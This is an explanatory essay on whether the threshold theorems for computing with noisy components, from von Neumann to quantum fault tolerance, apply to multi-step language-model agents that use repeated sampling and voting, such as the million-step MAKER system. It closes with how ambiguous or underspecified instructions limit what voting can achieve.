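# Do language-model agent errors behave like the random faults of threshold theorems?

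## What threshold theorems prove and what they assume

A threshold theorem proves that a machine whose parts sometimes fail can still run a computation of any length reliably. The parts must fail at a rate below some threshold, and the builder must add more of them, arranged to correct one another's errors. John von Neumann gave the first such argument in 1952, for networks of simple switches. Others later proved versions for arrays of automata and for quantum computers. Since 2025 researchers have applied the same reasoning to language-model agents, in one case to a run of more than a million steps without an error. But the theorems hold only for parts that fail in certain ways, and it is far from obvious that agents fail in those ways.

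A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, called the prompt. A sample is one continuation drawn at random from those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different samples. An agent is a language model that works on a task in a repeated cycle. In each cycle, the model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then proposes an action, which a surrounding program carries out. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) compares this arrangement to a computer, with the model as the processor, the context window (the text the model can read at one time) as working memory, and outside tools as the peripherals. A step is one unit of an agent's work, usually one model call that yields an action or an intermediate result. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps on a task. For example, an agent repairing a program might read a file,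 change a line and run the tests, which would be three steps of one trajectory. Asking the model five times for the same change would give five samples for one step. A fault, in a switch or a step, is an incorrect output.

Faults matter more as a trajectory gets longer. If each step independently has a 0.99 probability of being right and nothing catches the errors, a trajectory of 100 steps is free of faults about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps almost never is.

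### How a chain of noisy parts loses its input

John von Neumann set out the problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. His components, which he called organs, have a few inputs and one output, and each line between them either carries a pulse or does not. They were a crude model of nerve cells, but could also represent relays or vacuum tubes. Each organ gives the wrong output with a small probability ε.

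His first example is a memory: an organ that feeds its output back into its own input, so that after one pulse from outside it should go on firing for ever. Let ρ be the probability that the organ is in the right state. One cycle later it is in the right state if it was right and worked, or if it was wrong and a second fault happened to undo the damage:

ρ′ = (1 − ε)ρ + ε(1 − ρ)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives ρ′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(ρ − ½), so the distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε in every cycle. With ε = 0.01, an organ that starts in the right state is still in it with probability 0.57 after 100 cycles, and after 500 cycles that probability is very close to 0.5. Von Neumann stressed that the output's irrelevance is a bigger problem than its incorrectness. An output that was always wrong would still be useful because one could invert it, but an output that is wrong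 half the time has no connection with the input.

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, describes the same decay in terms of information. A gate that flips its output with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information its intended output would have carried about an earlier input. At ε = 0.01 this limit is about 96 per cent per gate, so a path of several hundred gates loses almost all the information.

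### Voting among three copies

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and connect their outputs to a majority organ, which passes on whatever at least two of its three inputs carry. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the other two. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) and all three with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority organ is itself a noisy part. Its output is wrong if the majority was wrong and the organ worked, or if the majority was right and the organ failed. Adding the two cases gives the error rate after the vote:

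f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

In a long computation the vote has to happen again and again, so what counts is the behaviour of f under repetition. Starting from an error rate of 0.10:

| Votes so far | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0.0103 | 0.423 |

With the better organs, the error rate falls and then stays at about 0.0103, however many votes follow. It cannot fall below 0.01, because the last organ fails that often and no later organ corrects its errors. With the worse organs, each vote adds more error than it removes, and the rate gradually rises towards one half, as it did in the memory without correction.

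The boundary between these two outcomes is ε = 1/6. When the error rate is near one half, a majority vote among three multiplies its distance from one half by 3/2, and the organ's own noise multiplies that distance by 1 − 2ε. The product of the two factors exceeds 1 exactly when ε is below 1/6. Above 1/6, voting among three moves the error rate closer to one half, even where the vote amplifies the distance most.

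Yet von Neumann could prove reliable computation only for ε below 0.0073. The smaller limit arises because a machine must do more than preserve signals. The formula for f needs the three inputs to have independent errors and to carry the same signal when all goes well. An organ that computes something new often receives inputs that ought to differ, and then a single wrong input may be enough to spoil the output. All one can say in that case is that the error rate after the organ is at most ε + 3η, which is worse than η. His construction therefore alternates the two operations, a vote to push the error down and a computing organ that may roughly triple it, and asks for a level η that survives the round trip:

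ε + 3f(η) ≤ η

This has a usable solution only if ε is below 0.0073, and at that limit the error level is 0.06. With ε = 0.0041, the machine can hold its error level at 0.02. Von Neumann did not consider 0.0073 fundamental, since more rounds of voting would raise the limit, but no number of rounds can raise it above 1/6 with this organ. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) calls the limit for restoring a signal the denoising threshold and the limit for computing with it the computation threshold.

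The scheme also required an impractical number of organs. Each layer added to the original machine triples the number, so a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ organs, which von Neumann reckoned was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of lines and the need to shuffle them

His practical proposal, multiplexing, replaces each line with a bundle of N lines that should all carry the same signal. A bundle means "yes" if nearly all its lines carry a pulse and "no" if hardly any do, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. In the best case he calculated, "nearly all" meant at least 93 per cent and "hardly any" at most 7 per cent. The last organ no longer limits the machine's accuracy, because no single line decides the answer.

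Organs that compute on bundles degrade them. Two bundles of five lines with one bad line each can combine into a bundle with two bad lines. So a restoring organ follows every computing stage to bring the bundle back towards unanimity. It splits each line into three and sends the resulting lines in groups of three to majority organs. If a tenth of the incoming lines are wrong and the organs work, about 2.8 per cent of the outgoing lines will be wrong.

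For machines built from one universal two-input organ (the Sheffer stroke, today's NAND gate), von Neumann found that multiplexing works if each organ's probability of malfunction, ε, is below 0.0107. At ε = 0.005, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions with a probability of about 3 in 100, one of 5,000 with about 4 in a million, and one of 10,000 with less than 1 in a billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors would need about 14,000 lines per bundle, which was impractical with the hardware of 1952. But the number of lines needed barely depends on the length of the job, and 25 per cent more lines would make the same machine about 1,600 times more reliable. As Tan and colleagues recount, Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved rigorously that the redundancy grows with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation a thousand times as long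 therefore needs only a fixed number of extra lines per bundle, which makes the argument attractive for long tasks.

Von Neumann's multiplexing construction requires a condition on the wiring. When a line splits into three, all three branches carry the same value, including any error. If they all went to the same majority organ, the vote could not correct that error. The restoring organ therefore contains a fixed permutation of the wires, which spreads the branches out so that the lines meeting at any organ are statistically independent. Loops make this harder because a signal can return to the organ it came from. Without the permutation, a multiplexed memory becomes N separate memories, and each one drifts independently until it is as likely to be wrong as right. Von Neumann wrote that it is then possible "that the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak", and goes on repeating them.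 He proposed a plausible permutation but did not prove that it works.

### How far faults may depend on one another

All these calculations use the simplest assumption about faults, that every organ fails with probability exactly ε in every operation, independently of the state of the network and of every other fault.

Von Neumann also stated a weaker assumption, which he thought "a good deal more realistic". Faults may depend on the general state of the network and on each other, provided that in any particular state an organ's probability of failing is at most ε. He did no calculations with this assumption. Near the end of the lectures he called a constant ε unrealistic, because an organ's probability of failing may depend on its inputs, change with time or with the organ's own history, and differ from its neighbour's. He left the analysis of that case to others.

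The weaker assumption provides most of what a proof needs. If "state" includes all the faults that have already happened, then for any k operations in order of time, the first fails with probability at most ε. Given that it failed, the second also fails with probability at most ε, and so on. The probability that all k fail is therefore at most εᵏ, even if no two of the faults are independent.

Péter Gács (1986) started from this product in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*. He constructed a row of identical automata, each of which reads only itself and its two neighbours, that can carry out arbitrarily large computations even though any automaton may err at any moment. He assumed that for every set E of places, where a place is one automaton at one time, the probability of errors at all the places in E is at most p^|E|, where |E| is the number of places in E. Spencer, Jain and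 colleagues (2026) give the same bound in *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* under its current name, local stochastic noise. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Good qLDPC Codes* (2025) gives each place j its own rate p_j, and the bound for a set is the product of the rates in it.

Proofs use the bound in a counting argument. A computation with error correction fails only if faults occur at enough places in some harmful pattern. The number of harmful patterns with r faults may grow exponentially, as C to the power r, but each has a probability of at most p to the power r. If p is well below 1/C, the sum of these probabilities over all patterns is tiny. *Local Quantum Fault Tolerance Without Expansion* (2026) still uses this kind of argument, which does not require faults to be independent.

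For quantum computers, the usual proof applies the idea in layers. It replaces each operation with a small group of operations that can absorb any single fault. A group fails only if at least two of its operations fail, so its failure rate is at most about Ap², where p is the failure rate of a single operation and A is the number of pairs whose joint failure can make the group fail. The proof then treats each group as a single operation and repeats the replacement. With A = 100 and p = 0.001, the failure rate falls to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ over four layers; with p = 0.02, the bound rises at each layer. The threshold in this example is 1/A, or 1 per cent. Spencer and colleagues point out that the real threshold varies with the code, the layout and the noise model, and that there is no theorem without assumptions about the noise.

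The assumption of local stochastic noise rules out a common cause that makes many locations fail at once. Suppose an event with a probability of one in a million makes every copy of an operation fail. With three copies and p = 0.01, this satisfies the bound of p³, which is also one in a million. With four copies, it exceeds the bound of p⁴. With a hundred copies, p would have to be at least 0.87 to satisfy the bound, which is too high for the theorem to be useful. Adding copies does not help, because redundancy cannot reduce the error rate below the probability of the shared failure.

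*Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation* covers designs that keep a run only if their checks detect no error. Discarding the other runs changes the probability of faults in those that remain. The correlations that local stochastic noise permits can make faults likely in the runs that pass, so the proof has to assume a stricter condition on the noise.

Redundancy also has to be organised in the right way. Gács considered a row of cells that all store the same bit, where each cell repeatedly takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours. This vote corrects a single wrong cell but not a group of two or more adjacent wrong cells. By his estimate, a row of any length loses its bit after about 1/p² steps. His construction avoids this with a hierarchy of blocks that repairs itself, and the proof takes dozens of pages. Gács observed that von Neumann's task was simpler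 in one respect, because he could assume that the wiring of his circuits was free of errors.

### Exact thresholds for noisy gates

Later work replaced von Neumann's limits with exact ones, mostly for formulas, which are circuits in which every gate sends its output to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller showed that the threshold for gates with three inputs is 1/6, so computing can tolerate as much noise as restoring a signal can. Evans and Schulman extended this to any odd number k of inputs, where the threshold is ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k·B), with B the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things out of k − 1. Five inputs give about 0.233. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) proves that the best possible threshold for two inputs is (3 − √7)/4, about 8.86 per cent, which Evans and Pippenger had already reached with NAND gates. For circuits in general, there is a gap between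 the noise known to be tolerable and the noise known to be too much. Sun's account of the information argument shows that noise of ½ − 1/(2√k) or more makes reliable computation impossible, because each gate passes on so little information that even k inputs cannot make up the loss. With three inputs this limit is about 0.21, compared with 1/6 for formulas. Unger conjectured that, for two-input gates, the lower formula threshold holds for circuits too.

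These figures assume that all gates fail at exactly the same rate. *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible* (Unger, 2010) shows that there is a rate below 8.86 per cent at which two-input gates suffice for any formula if they all fail at that rate, but an adversary who may make some of them perfect can prevent almost all functions from being computed. A guarantee that gates fail at no more than a given rate is therefore less useful than a guarantee that they all fail at exactly that rate. Unger also notes that reliable computation remains possible at some lower constant rate, even if the noise at a gate depends on its inputs and on what earlier gates did. Von Neumann's weaker assumption is thus sound in principle, but the threshold is smaller and unknown.

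### The premises

The argument applies to an agent only if steps take the place of gates, samples take the place of copies, and these steps and samples meet six conditions.

1. **Each part has one correct output.** The design of a circuit fixes what every line should carry at every moment. Without that, neither "fault" nor "restore" has a meaning.

2. **Outputs come from a small fixed set.** Von Neumann's lines have two states. Tan and colleagues allow any finite number q of symbols and find that more symbols can help: with votes among very many inputs, the tolerable fault rate approaches (q − 1)/q, or 90 per cent for ten symbols. Their result supposes that faults spread evenly over the wrong symbols. If all faults land on the same wrong symbol, a vote fails as soon as the fault rate passes one half.

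3. **The fault rate is bounded in every state.** An average is not enough. Gács treats only faults that pass, after which the part follows its rule again; a part that breaks and stays broken has a fault rate of 1 from then on.

4. **Copies do not fail together.** They need not be independent, but the probability of a joint failure must fall exponentially with the number of copies. *Odds Law* (2026), which transfers the threshold idea from circuits to problem-solving, likewise finds that correlation caps what voting can gain.

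5. **Faults are not chosen by an opponent.** Local stochastic noise lets a faulty part do the most harmful thing available, but the bound limits how often faults coincide. An opponent who can place them at will is outside it, as are Byzantine faults, in which a part may send different false messages to different receivers, unless some other rule limits their number.

6. **The organ that restores the signal is good enough.** Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, proved how central this is. If a builder may choose among circuits at random, reliable computation is possible exactly when the available parts suffice for an amplifier, which turns several independent, slightly reliable bits into one more reliable bit, and for an inverter that is right more than half the time.

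## The same argument applied to language-model agents

If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, the probability that it completes a million steps without a fault is about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. A better model would raise that probability, but for a 50% chance of finishing without a fault, the error rate would have to fall from one step in a hundred to about seven in ten million.

This calculation uses the product rule, in which the probability that a whole trajectory is right equals the product of the probabilities that each step is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The rule makes no assumption about faults until a single number replaces all the factors. *Odds Law* gives the range of outcomes without that assumption. If each of a million steps is right in 99 per cent of runs, and faults may depend on one another in any way, the share of clean runs can be anywhere from 0 to 99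 per cent. It is 99 per cent if all the faults fall in the same 1 per cent of runs.

There is some direct evidence that the simple version works for short tasks. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations. Each step multiplies the last result by one number, adds another and keeps the final 16 digits. They had measured an error rate of 4.9 per cent per step on separate problems, which predicts that 44.8 per cent of chains will be right throughout. In the test, the model got 51 out of 100 chains right throughout, which is close enough to the prediction for the difference to be chance.

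### One step per call, and a vote on each

Dividing a task into smaller pieces does not by itself avoid the product rule. A task split into a million calls can fail at any of them, and the pieces do different work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts this with noisy circuits, where a gate's inputs are redundant copies that provide error correction.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) added the copies in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. According to Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory built MAKER, reasoning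 models of early 2025 such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks when they had to write out the whole solution, even when they had room to write more.

MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no record of earlier moves or the reasoning behind them. The model must reply with the next move and the resulting position.

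A surrounding program samples several replies to the same prompt and counts each as a vote for the pair of move and position it contains. Two replies count toward the same pair only if they match exactly. The program stops sampling as soon as one pair has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. (Abraham Wald's sequential test in statistics similarly stops once the evidence for one hypothesis is far enough ahead.) The program then puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

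The program discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, without counting it as a vote, and draws another. Meyerson and colleagues noticed in early trials that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its reply tends to be rambling or garbled, so they treat both as signs that the content is probably wrong too. Developers more often write software to repair malformed answers.

### How much voting helps

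Let p be the probability that a single reply is right, and assume the worst case for voting, in which all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes by which the right answer wins, and swap every vote in it. The swapped sequence makes the wrong answer win. It has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. Every winning sequence has exactly one such partner. The odds against the right answer are therefore ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, and the vote gets the step right with probability

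1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A task of s steps comes out right with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99 and a million steps, k = 3 brings the error rate down to about one step in a million, and the whole run succeeds with a probability of about 36 per cent. With k = 4 the error rate is about one in 100 million and the run succeeds with a probability of 99 per cent. Each further vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, which is enough for a task 99 times as long. To finish s steps with probability t, the lead has to be about

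k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The lead thus grows with the logarithm of the task's length, as the redundancy does in von Neumann's bundles.

The right answer gains 2p − 1 votes on its rival with each reply, on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The whole task takes s times as many, and for a fixed p the cost grows as s ln s. Here is what a 95 per cent chance of completing a million steps requires:

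| Probability that one reply is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 420 | 21,000 |

In this worst case, voting works exactly when p is above one half, so the threshold is an error rate of 50 per cent. Von Neumann's threshold was much lower, at 0.73 per cent, because his voting organs were as faulty as the rest of the machine. Here an ordinary program counts the votes, and it almost never miscounts.

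The same arithmetic explains why MAKER gives each call a single step. If a call had to produce m steps at once, all of them would be right with probability pᵐ, and the most likely wrong reply, which contains one particular error, would have probability (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The ratio of the two is the same as before, so the vote would be just as decisive. But these two candidates together account for only a fraction pᵐ⁻¹ of all replies, and the rest are spread over other wrong answers and don't help settle the vote. Each vote therefore needs 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as many calls, a factor that grows exponentially with m.

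At p = 0.99, that factor is 1.1 for ten steps per call, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand. This rules out long stretches of work in one call but is a weaker argument against short ones. Ten moves per call might save money, since the model has to reread the same instructions on each call. The formula treats p as constant, but Meyerson and colleagues expect it to fall as a model's context fills up with its earlier moves, which gives them a separate reason to use the smallest possible steps.

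### The run with twenty disks

Before the main run, they measured how often various models got a single move wrong, given a correct position and a correct previous move. The error rates stayed flat as the number of disks increased, and small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. They used these rates and current prices to estimate the cost of the full task with each model, and chose OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors and gpt-4.1-nano was cheaper per token (a word or part of a word), but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected total cost among the proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable. For a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gave k = 3.

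The length limit was 750 tokens. The first reply to each prompt used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most probable token, and the others used 0.1, which adds a little randomness. With these settings MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This was the expected outcome, because short replies were wrong about once in a thousand, and at that rate the formula gives a success probability of 99.9 per cent. Most steps needed only the minimum of three votes, but a few were much harder for no apparent reason, and one took 18.

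Two details of the set-up affect what we can infer from this. The strategy in the prompt left the model almost nothing to decide. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. The format check also rejected any position that did not contain each of the twenty disks exactly once, so a small part of the error correction came from the rules of the puzzle and not from the votes.

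The flat error rates matter because the formula holds only if p is the same at every step. MAKER's design makes this likely because every call starts from a fresh prompt of about the same length, so no history accumulates that could mislead the model. The finding does not extend to an agent that reads a growing record of its own work.

### What the authors assume

Meyerson and colleagues state most of the limits themselves. Someone must divide the task into steps beforehand. Each step must be small enough that a sample is likely to be right and that the right answer is the modal answer, the single most probable output for the prompt. Their calculations also give all steps the same error rate and treat the errors as independent. They consider this reasonable for steps as uniform as these, but warn that in a long task a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make the whole process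 fail.

They also distinguish insight, which is finding ideas, plans and strategies, from execution, which is carrying them out. The experiment deliberately tested only execution, because a test that mixes the two makes it hard to tell which one failed. They write that insight may come with uncertainty at each step that no amount of voting removes.

The paper acknowledges that a few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but uses the puzzle because it supplies a very long chain of steps with known answers. In response to the objection that real tasks usually survive a few errors, the paper argues that some safety-critical tasks do not, and that allowing no errors reveals rare kinds of failure that a laxer test would miss.

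They also tested a preliminary system that had to find its own steps for multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Some model calls split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the smallest pieces, and others voted on the proposed splits and the combined answers. With more votes, the system reached a perfect score on five digits and 95 per cent on six. Finding the steps is closer to insight, though multiplication has a well-known procedure. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into small enough steps at an acceptable cost.

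### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to checking invoices, routing customers' queries and analysing contracts. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. Their system divides a task into small actions and runs each one five times, on models from different companies and at a temperature of 0.7. It then groups answers with similar meanings. If the largest group is big enough, a model picks the best answer in it; otherwise the system draws more answers, up to thirteen.

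The underlying theory is a formula for the probability that a majority of n independent answers is wrong. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the formula gives 0.116 per cent for five agents, and Patel and colleagues report 0.11 per cent. For thirteen agents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, and they report 3.4 per million.

The figure for thirteen votes is difficult to accept because its formula does not describe this system, which goes on to thirteen answers only when the first five disagree. Under the same worst-case counting, at least four of the first five answers will be wrong about 30 times per million actions. If those wrong answers agree with one another, the system accepts them at once, without collecting the later votes that might correct them.

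The reported disagreement also does not fit the theory. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5 per cent, two or more of five answers would be wrong in 2.3 per cent of actions, but Patel and colleagues found contested votes in about 11 per cent. Either some actions had much higher error rates than others, or the grouping step separated answers with the same meaning.

They do consider correlated errors. In their model, all agents succeed or fail together with probability ρ, and otherwise err independently, which gives an error rate of

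(1 − ρ) × (rate for independent errors) + ρ × (rate for one agent)

They estimate ρ at 0.42 without varied sampling, 0.18 with varied temperatures and 0.08 with models from different families. With a ρ of 0.08, the formula gives an error rate of 0.4 per cent, more than a thousand times the rate they claim. They conclude that the system could tolerate a ρ of about 0.99, but they made an algebra error. The correct maximum for thirteen agents is about 0.00005.

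Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot remove systematic errors, which recur when a step is sampled again because the wrong answer is the most common one. Their theory assumes that such errors do not occur.

### A theorem with the margin stated

Zhao and colleagues give the most careful version of the argument. They consider a chain of n steps in which one error spoils every later step. The central quantity is the margin, which is the probability of the correct output minus that of the most probable wrong output. They assume that the margin is at least γ at every correct state, that repeated samples at a state are independent, and that each state has at most A possible wrong outputs.

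If one draws m samples at a step, the probability that a particular wrong output gets at least as many votes as the right one is at most e to the power −mγ²/2. Adding this up over A wrong outputs and n steps gives the number of samples per step that keeps the probability of any failure below δ:

m = (2/γ²) ln(An/δ)

The right answer does not need a majority. Suppose it appears in 40 per cent of samples and each of two wrong answers appears in 30 per cent. Its margin over each wrong answer is 0.1, and about 3,500 samples per step are enough for a 95 per cent chance of completing a million steps. This takes a lot of computation but works in principle, whereas requiring p above one half would have excluded this case.

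They also proved that such methods can't use substantially fewer calls. On a path through a branching tree where a wrong turn looks just like a right one, even in hindsight, any method that samples only at the current step and receives no sign of whether it was right needs on the order of (n/γ²) ln(n/δ) calls. At a constant margin, any such method therefore needs on the order of s ln s calls, as MAKER does, however it counts votes.

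Unlike a calculation with averages, this theorem sets a condition on every state. An average error rate of 1 per cent may mean that every step fails once in a hundred samples, in which case voting removes nearly all the errors. It may also mean that one step in a hundred fails every time, in which case no number of votes will get the agent past the first such step. In the tests on GPT-6 Astra, the average error rate predicted fairly well how many chains would succeed without voting, but the share of wrong samples varied sharply from one state to another, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single error rate does not describe their data. *LEAD* (2026) likewise finds that first-to-ahead-by-3 voting is effective on MAKER's puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, but not sufficient on Checkers Jumping, a similar puzzle where a few steps are much harder than the others.

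### Trees and networks of agents

*Odds Law* extends the argument from chains to trees, where each problem splits into several smaller ones. If each problem splits into three, solvers are right 55 per cent of the time, and combining their answers works 90 per cent of the time, then the final answer is right 15 per cent of the time after one level of splitting and 0.3 per cent after two. Suppose instead that each of the 121 answers in a tree with four levels of splitting must pass seven independent tests, and that each test accepts right answers four times as often as wrong ones. The whole tree is then right at least 99 per cent of the time. Deep trees can be reliable if some process restores reliability at every level, as in von Neumann's alternation of computing and voting.

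*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER to a model from coding theory in which local cross-checks drive the error rate towards zero. It describes the similarity as only structural, because the model's checks settle a claim by logic, whereas MAKER relies on repeated random draws.

### How the systems correspond to the premises

The three versions of the argument for chains of steps treat the six conditions as follows:

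| Condition | MAKER | The Six Sigma Agent | The theorem of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct output | The strategy fixes each move and position | Part of the definition of an action | One correct next state |
| A small set of outputs | Votes count only if they match exactly | A program groups similar answers | At most A wrong outputs |
| Fault rate bounded in every state | One p for all steps; a fresh prompt each time | Below 50% for every well-formed action | Margin of at least γ at every correct state |
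| Copies do not fail together | Independent samples; the program discards suspect replies | Different models and a higher temperature | Independent samples |
| No opponent | No outside text enters the prompts | Errors are not adversarial | Fixed probabilities at each state |
| A good restoring organ | A program counts the votes | Grouping by similarity, then a model's choice | An exact count |

MAKER meets several of these conditions by design. Its outputs are short lists of numbers, which a program can compare without judgement, and the puzzle has no opponent. Its evidence for the fault rate and the independence of samples comes only from measurements on this one task. For example, Meyerson and colleagues succeeded when sampling at a temperature of 0.1, although Patel and colleagues advise against going below 0.3 because the answers become too similar for voting to help much.

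The Six Sigma Agent relies more on assumptions. It defines each action as having exactly one correct output, yet Patel and colleagues attribute the contested votes in customer support to subjective routing decisions. Its restoring organ is also less reliable than a plain vote count. Two invoice totals that differ in one digit may look similar enough to be grouped together, and a single model call, with its own error rate, then chooses between them. Von Neumann found the same limit in his simplest scheme, where the result could never be more reliable than the last organ.

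MAKER avoids that limit, but it keeps only one position after each vote and gives it to every later call, whereas von Neumann's bundles never depend on a single line. Ordinary computer memory stores that position without faults, so no errors arise between votes. But if a vote picks the wrong position, all later samples start from it and cannot outvote it. The error rate after voting must therefore stay well below one in s, and k has to grow with the length of the task.

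## Steps without a single correct output

A NAND gate's truth table gives one correct output for each of its four possible inputs, so an engineer can compare the gate's behaviour with the table and calculate the share of mismatches, ε. Each of MAKER's steps on the Towers of Hanoi also has a single correct output. Most of the work that people give to agents has no table of correct outputs. For example, an instruction to clean up a customer list may not settle whether two entries with the same name and different addresses are one customer. An output is a fault only relative to a specification, meaning whatever determines which outputs of a step count as correct. The specification can be a set of instructions, a test suite or an intention in the user's head.

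### Acceptable sets, rival readings and hidden standards

Some steps have several acceptable outputs. An agent that has to sort a list, for example, can use any of a dozen correct algorithms. The error rate is then the probability of an output outside the acceptable set, which is as well defined as ε. But von Neumann's condition that copies should agree when they work properly no longer holds, so an outvoted answer may be as good as the winning one. The acceptable set can also depend on earlier choices. A program may store times in UTC or in local time, but once one function uses UTC, the others must too, so the error rate of a later step is defined only given the earlier choices.

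Other steps can be read in more than one way. "Delete the old backups" could mean the backups older than a month or all except the latest, and the user means only one of these. An output that is correct under one reading is wrong under the other, so each reading has its own error rate and the wording alone doesn't determine one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements and so allows several valid but mutually inconsistent behaviours.

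A task with a hidden standard has a definite right answer, but the agent cannot see what makes it right. The standard may be a test suite the agent cannot access or an unwritten house rule. Whoever holds the standard can easily measure the error rate, but the agent's samples depend only on what it can see. If two tasks have the same prompt and files but their hidden standards require different outputs, the votes have the same distribution in both, and an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If the more common standard applies in 70 per cent of such cases, no vote can be right in more than 70 per cent of them, however many samples it uses. The same limit holds when a task has rival readings and nothing the agent can see favours the intended one. A shared cause of failure sets the same kind of limit in the threshold theorems.

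### A 60/40 split between two readings

Suppose that 60 per cent of samples take one reading of an instruction and 40 per cent take the intended one, and that every sample carries out its reading perfectly. Measured against the user's intention, a single sample fails 60 per cent of the time. With first-to-ahead-by-k voting, the intended reading wins with probability

1 / (1 + 1.5ᵏ)

which is 23 per cent for k = 3 and 1.7 per cent for k = 10. Voting turns a step that usually fails into one that almost always fails. In the terms that Zhao and colleagues use, the intended reading has a margin of −0.2, and their theorem requires a positive one.

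Now suppose that ten steps have to share a reading, as ten functions have to share a time format. Single samples agree throughout with probability 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Voting changes this dramatically:

| Method | One step follows the intended reading | Ten steps share a reading | Ten steps all follow the intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per step | 40% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
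| Voting with k = 3 | 23% | 7.5% | below 0.0001% |
| Voting with k = 10 | 1.7% | 84% | practically 0 |
| Voting with k = 20 | 0.03% | 99.7% | practically 0 |
| One sample picks a reading, and all ten prompts state it | 40% | 100% | 40% |

So voting makes the outputs more consistent with the common reading, whether or not the user intended it. This consistency has some value, because a program that mixes two time formats is broken on any reading, while one that uses the wrong format throughout may need only one correction. If both formats are acceptable, consistency is all the user needs. But the method in the last row achieves more consistency with only one sample, and it keeps the 40 per cent chance of being right.

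Voting looks better when the comparison is made across many users. Suppose the model's samples split between the readings in the same proportion as users' intentions, with 60 per cent of users wanting the common reading. Voting then satisfies about 60 per cent of users, while single samples satisfy 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²). But the other 40 per cent now get the wrong reading nearly every time, whereas with single samples a second attempt had a fair chance of correcting it. Extra votes lower the overall error rate towards 40 per cent, not zero.

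### How much real instructions leave out

Everyday instructions are often incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements afterwards, and an agent could have inferred 52 per cent of these from the project itself.

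Liu and colleagues then built 64 tasks in which the user does not know all the requirements but the project contains evidence of each one. In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a plain retry would charge those customers twice. Each task has five requirements, and the opening instruction covers at most two. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, completed 61 to 83 per cent of the tasks when the instruction listed every requirement. With the partial instruction, they completed 3 to 28 per cent at the first attempt, even though they were prompted to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project. After four attempts, with a simulated user reporting problems between attempts, they had completed 23 to 63 per cent.

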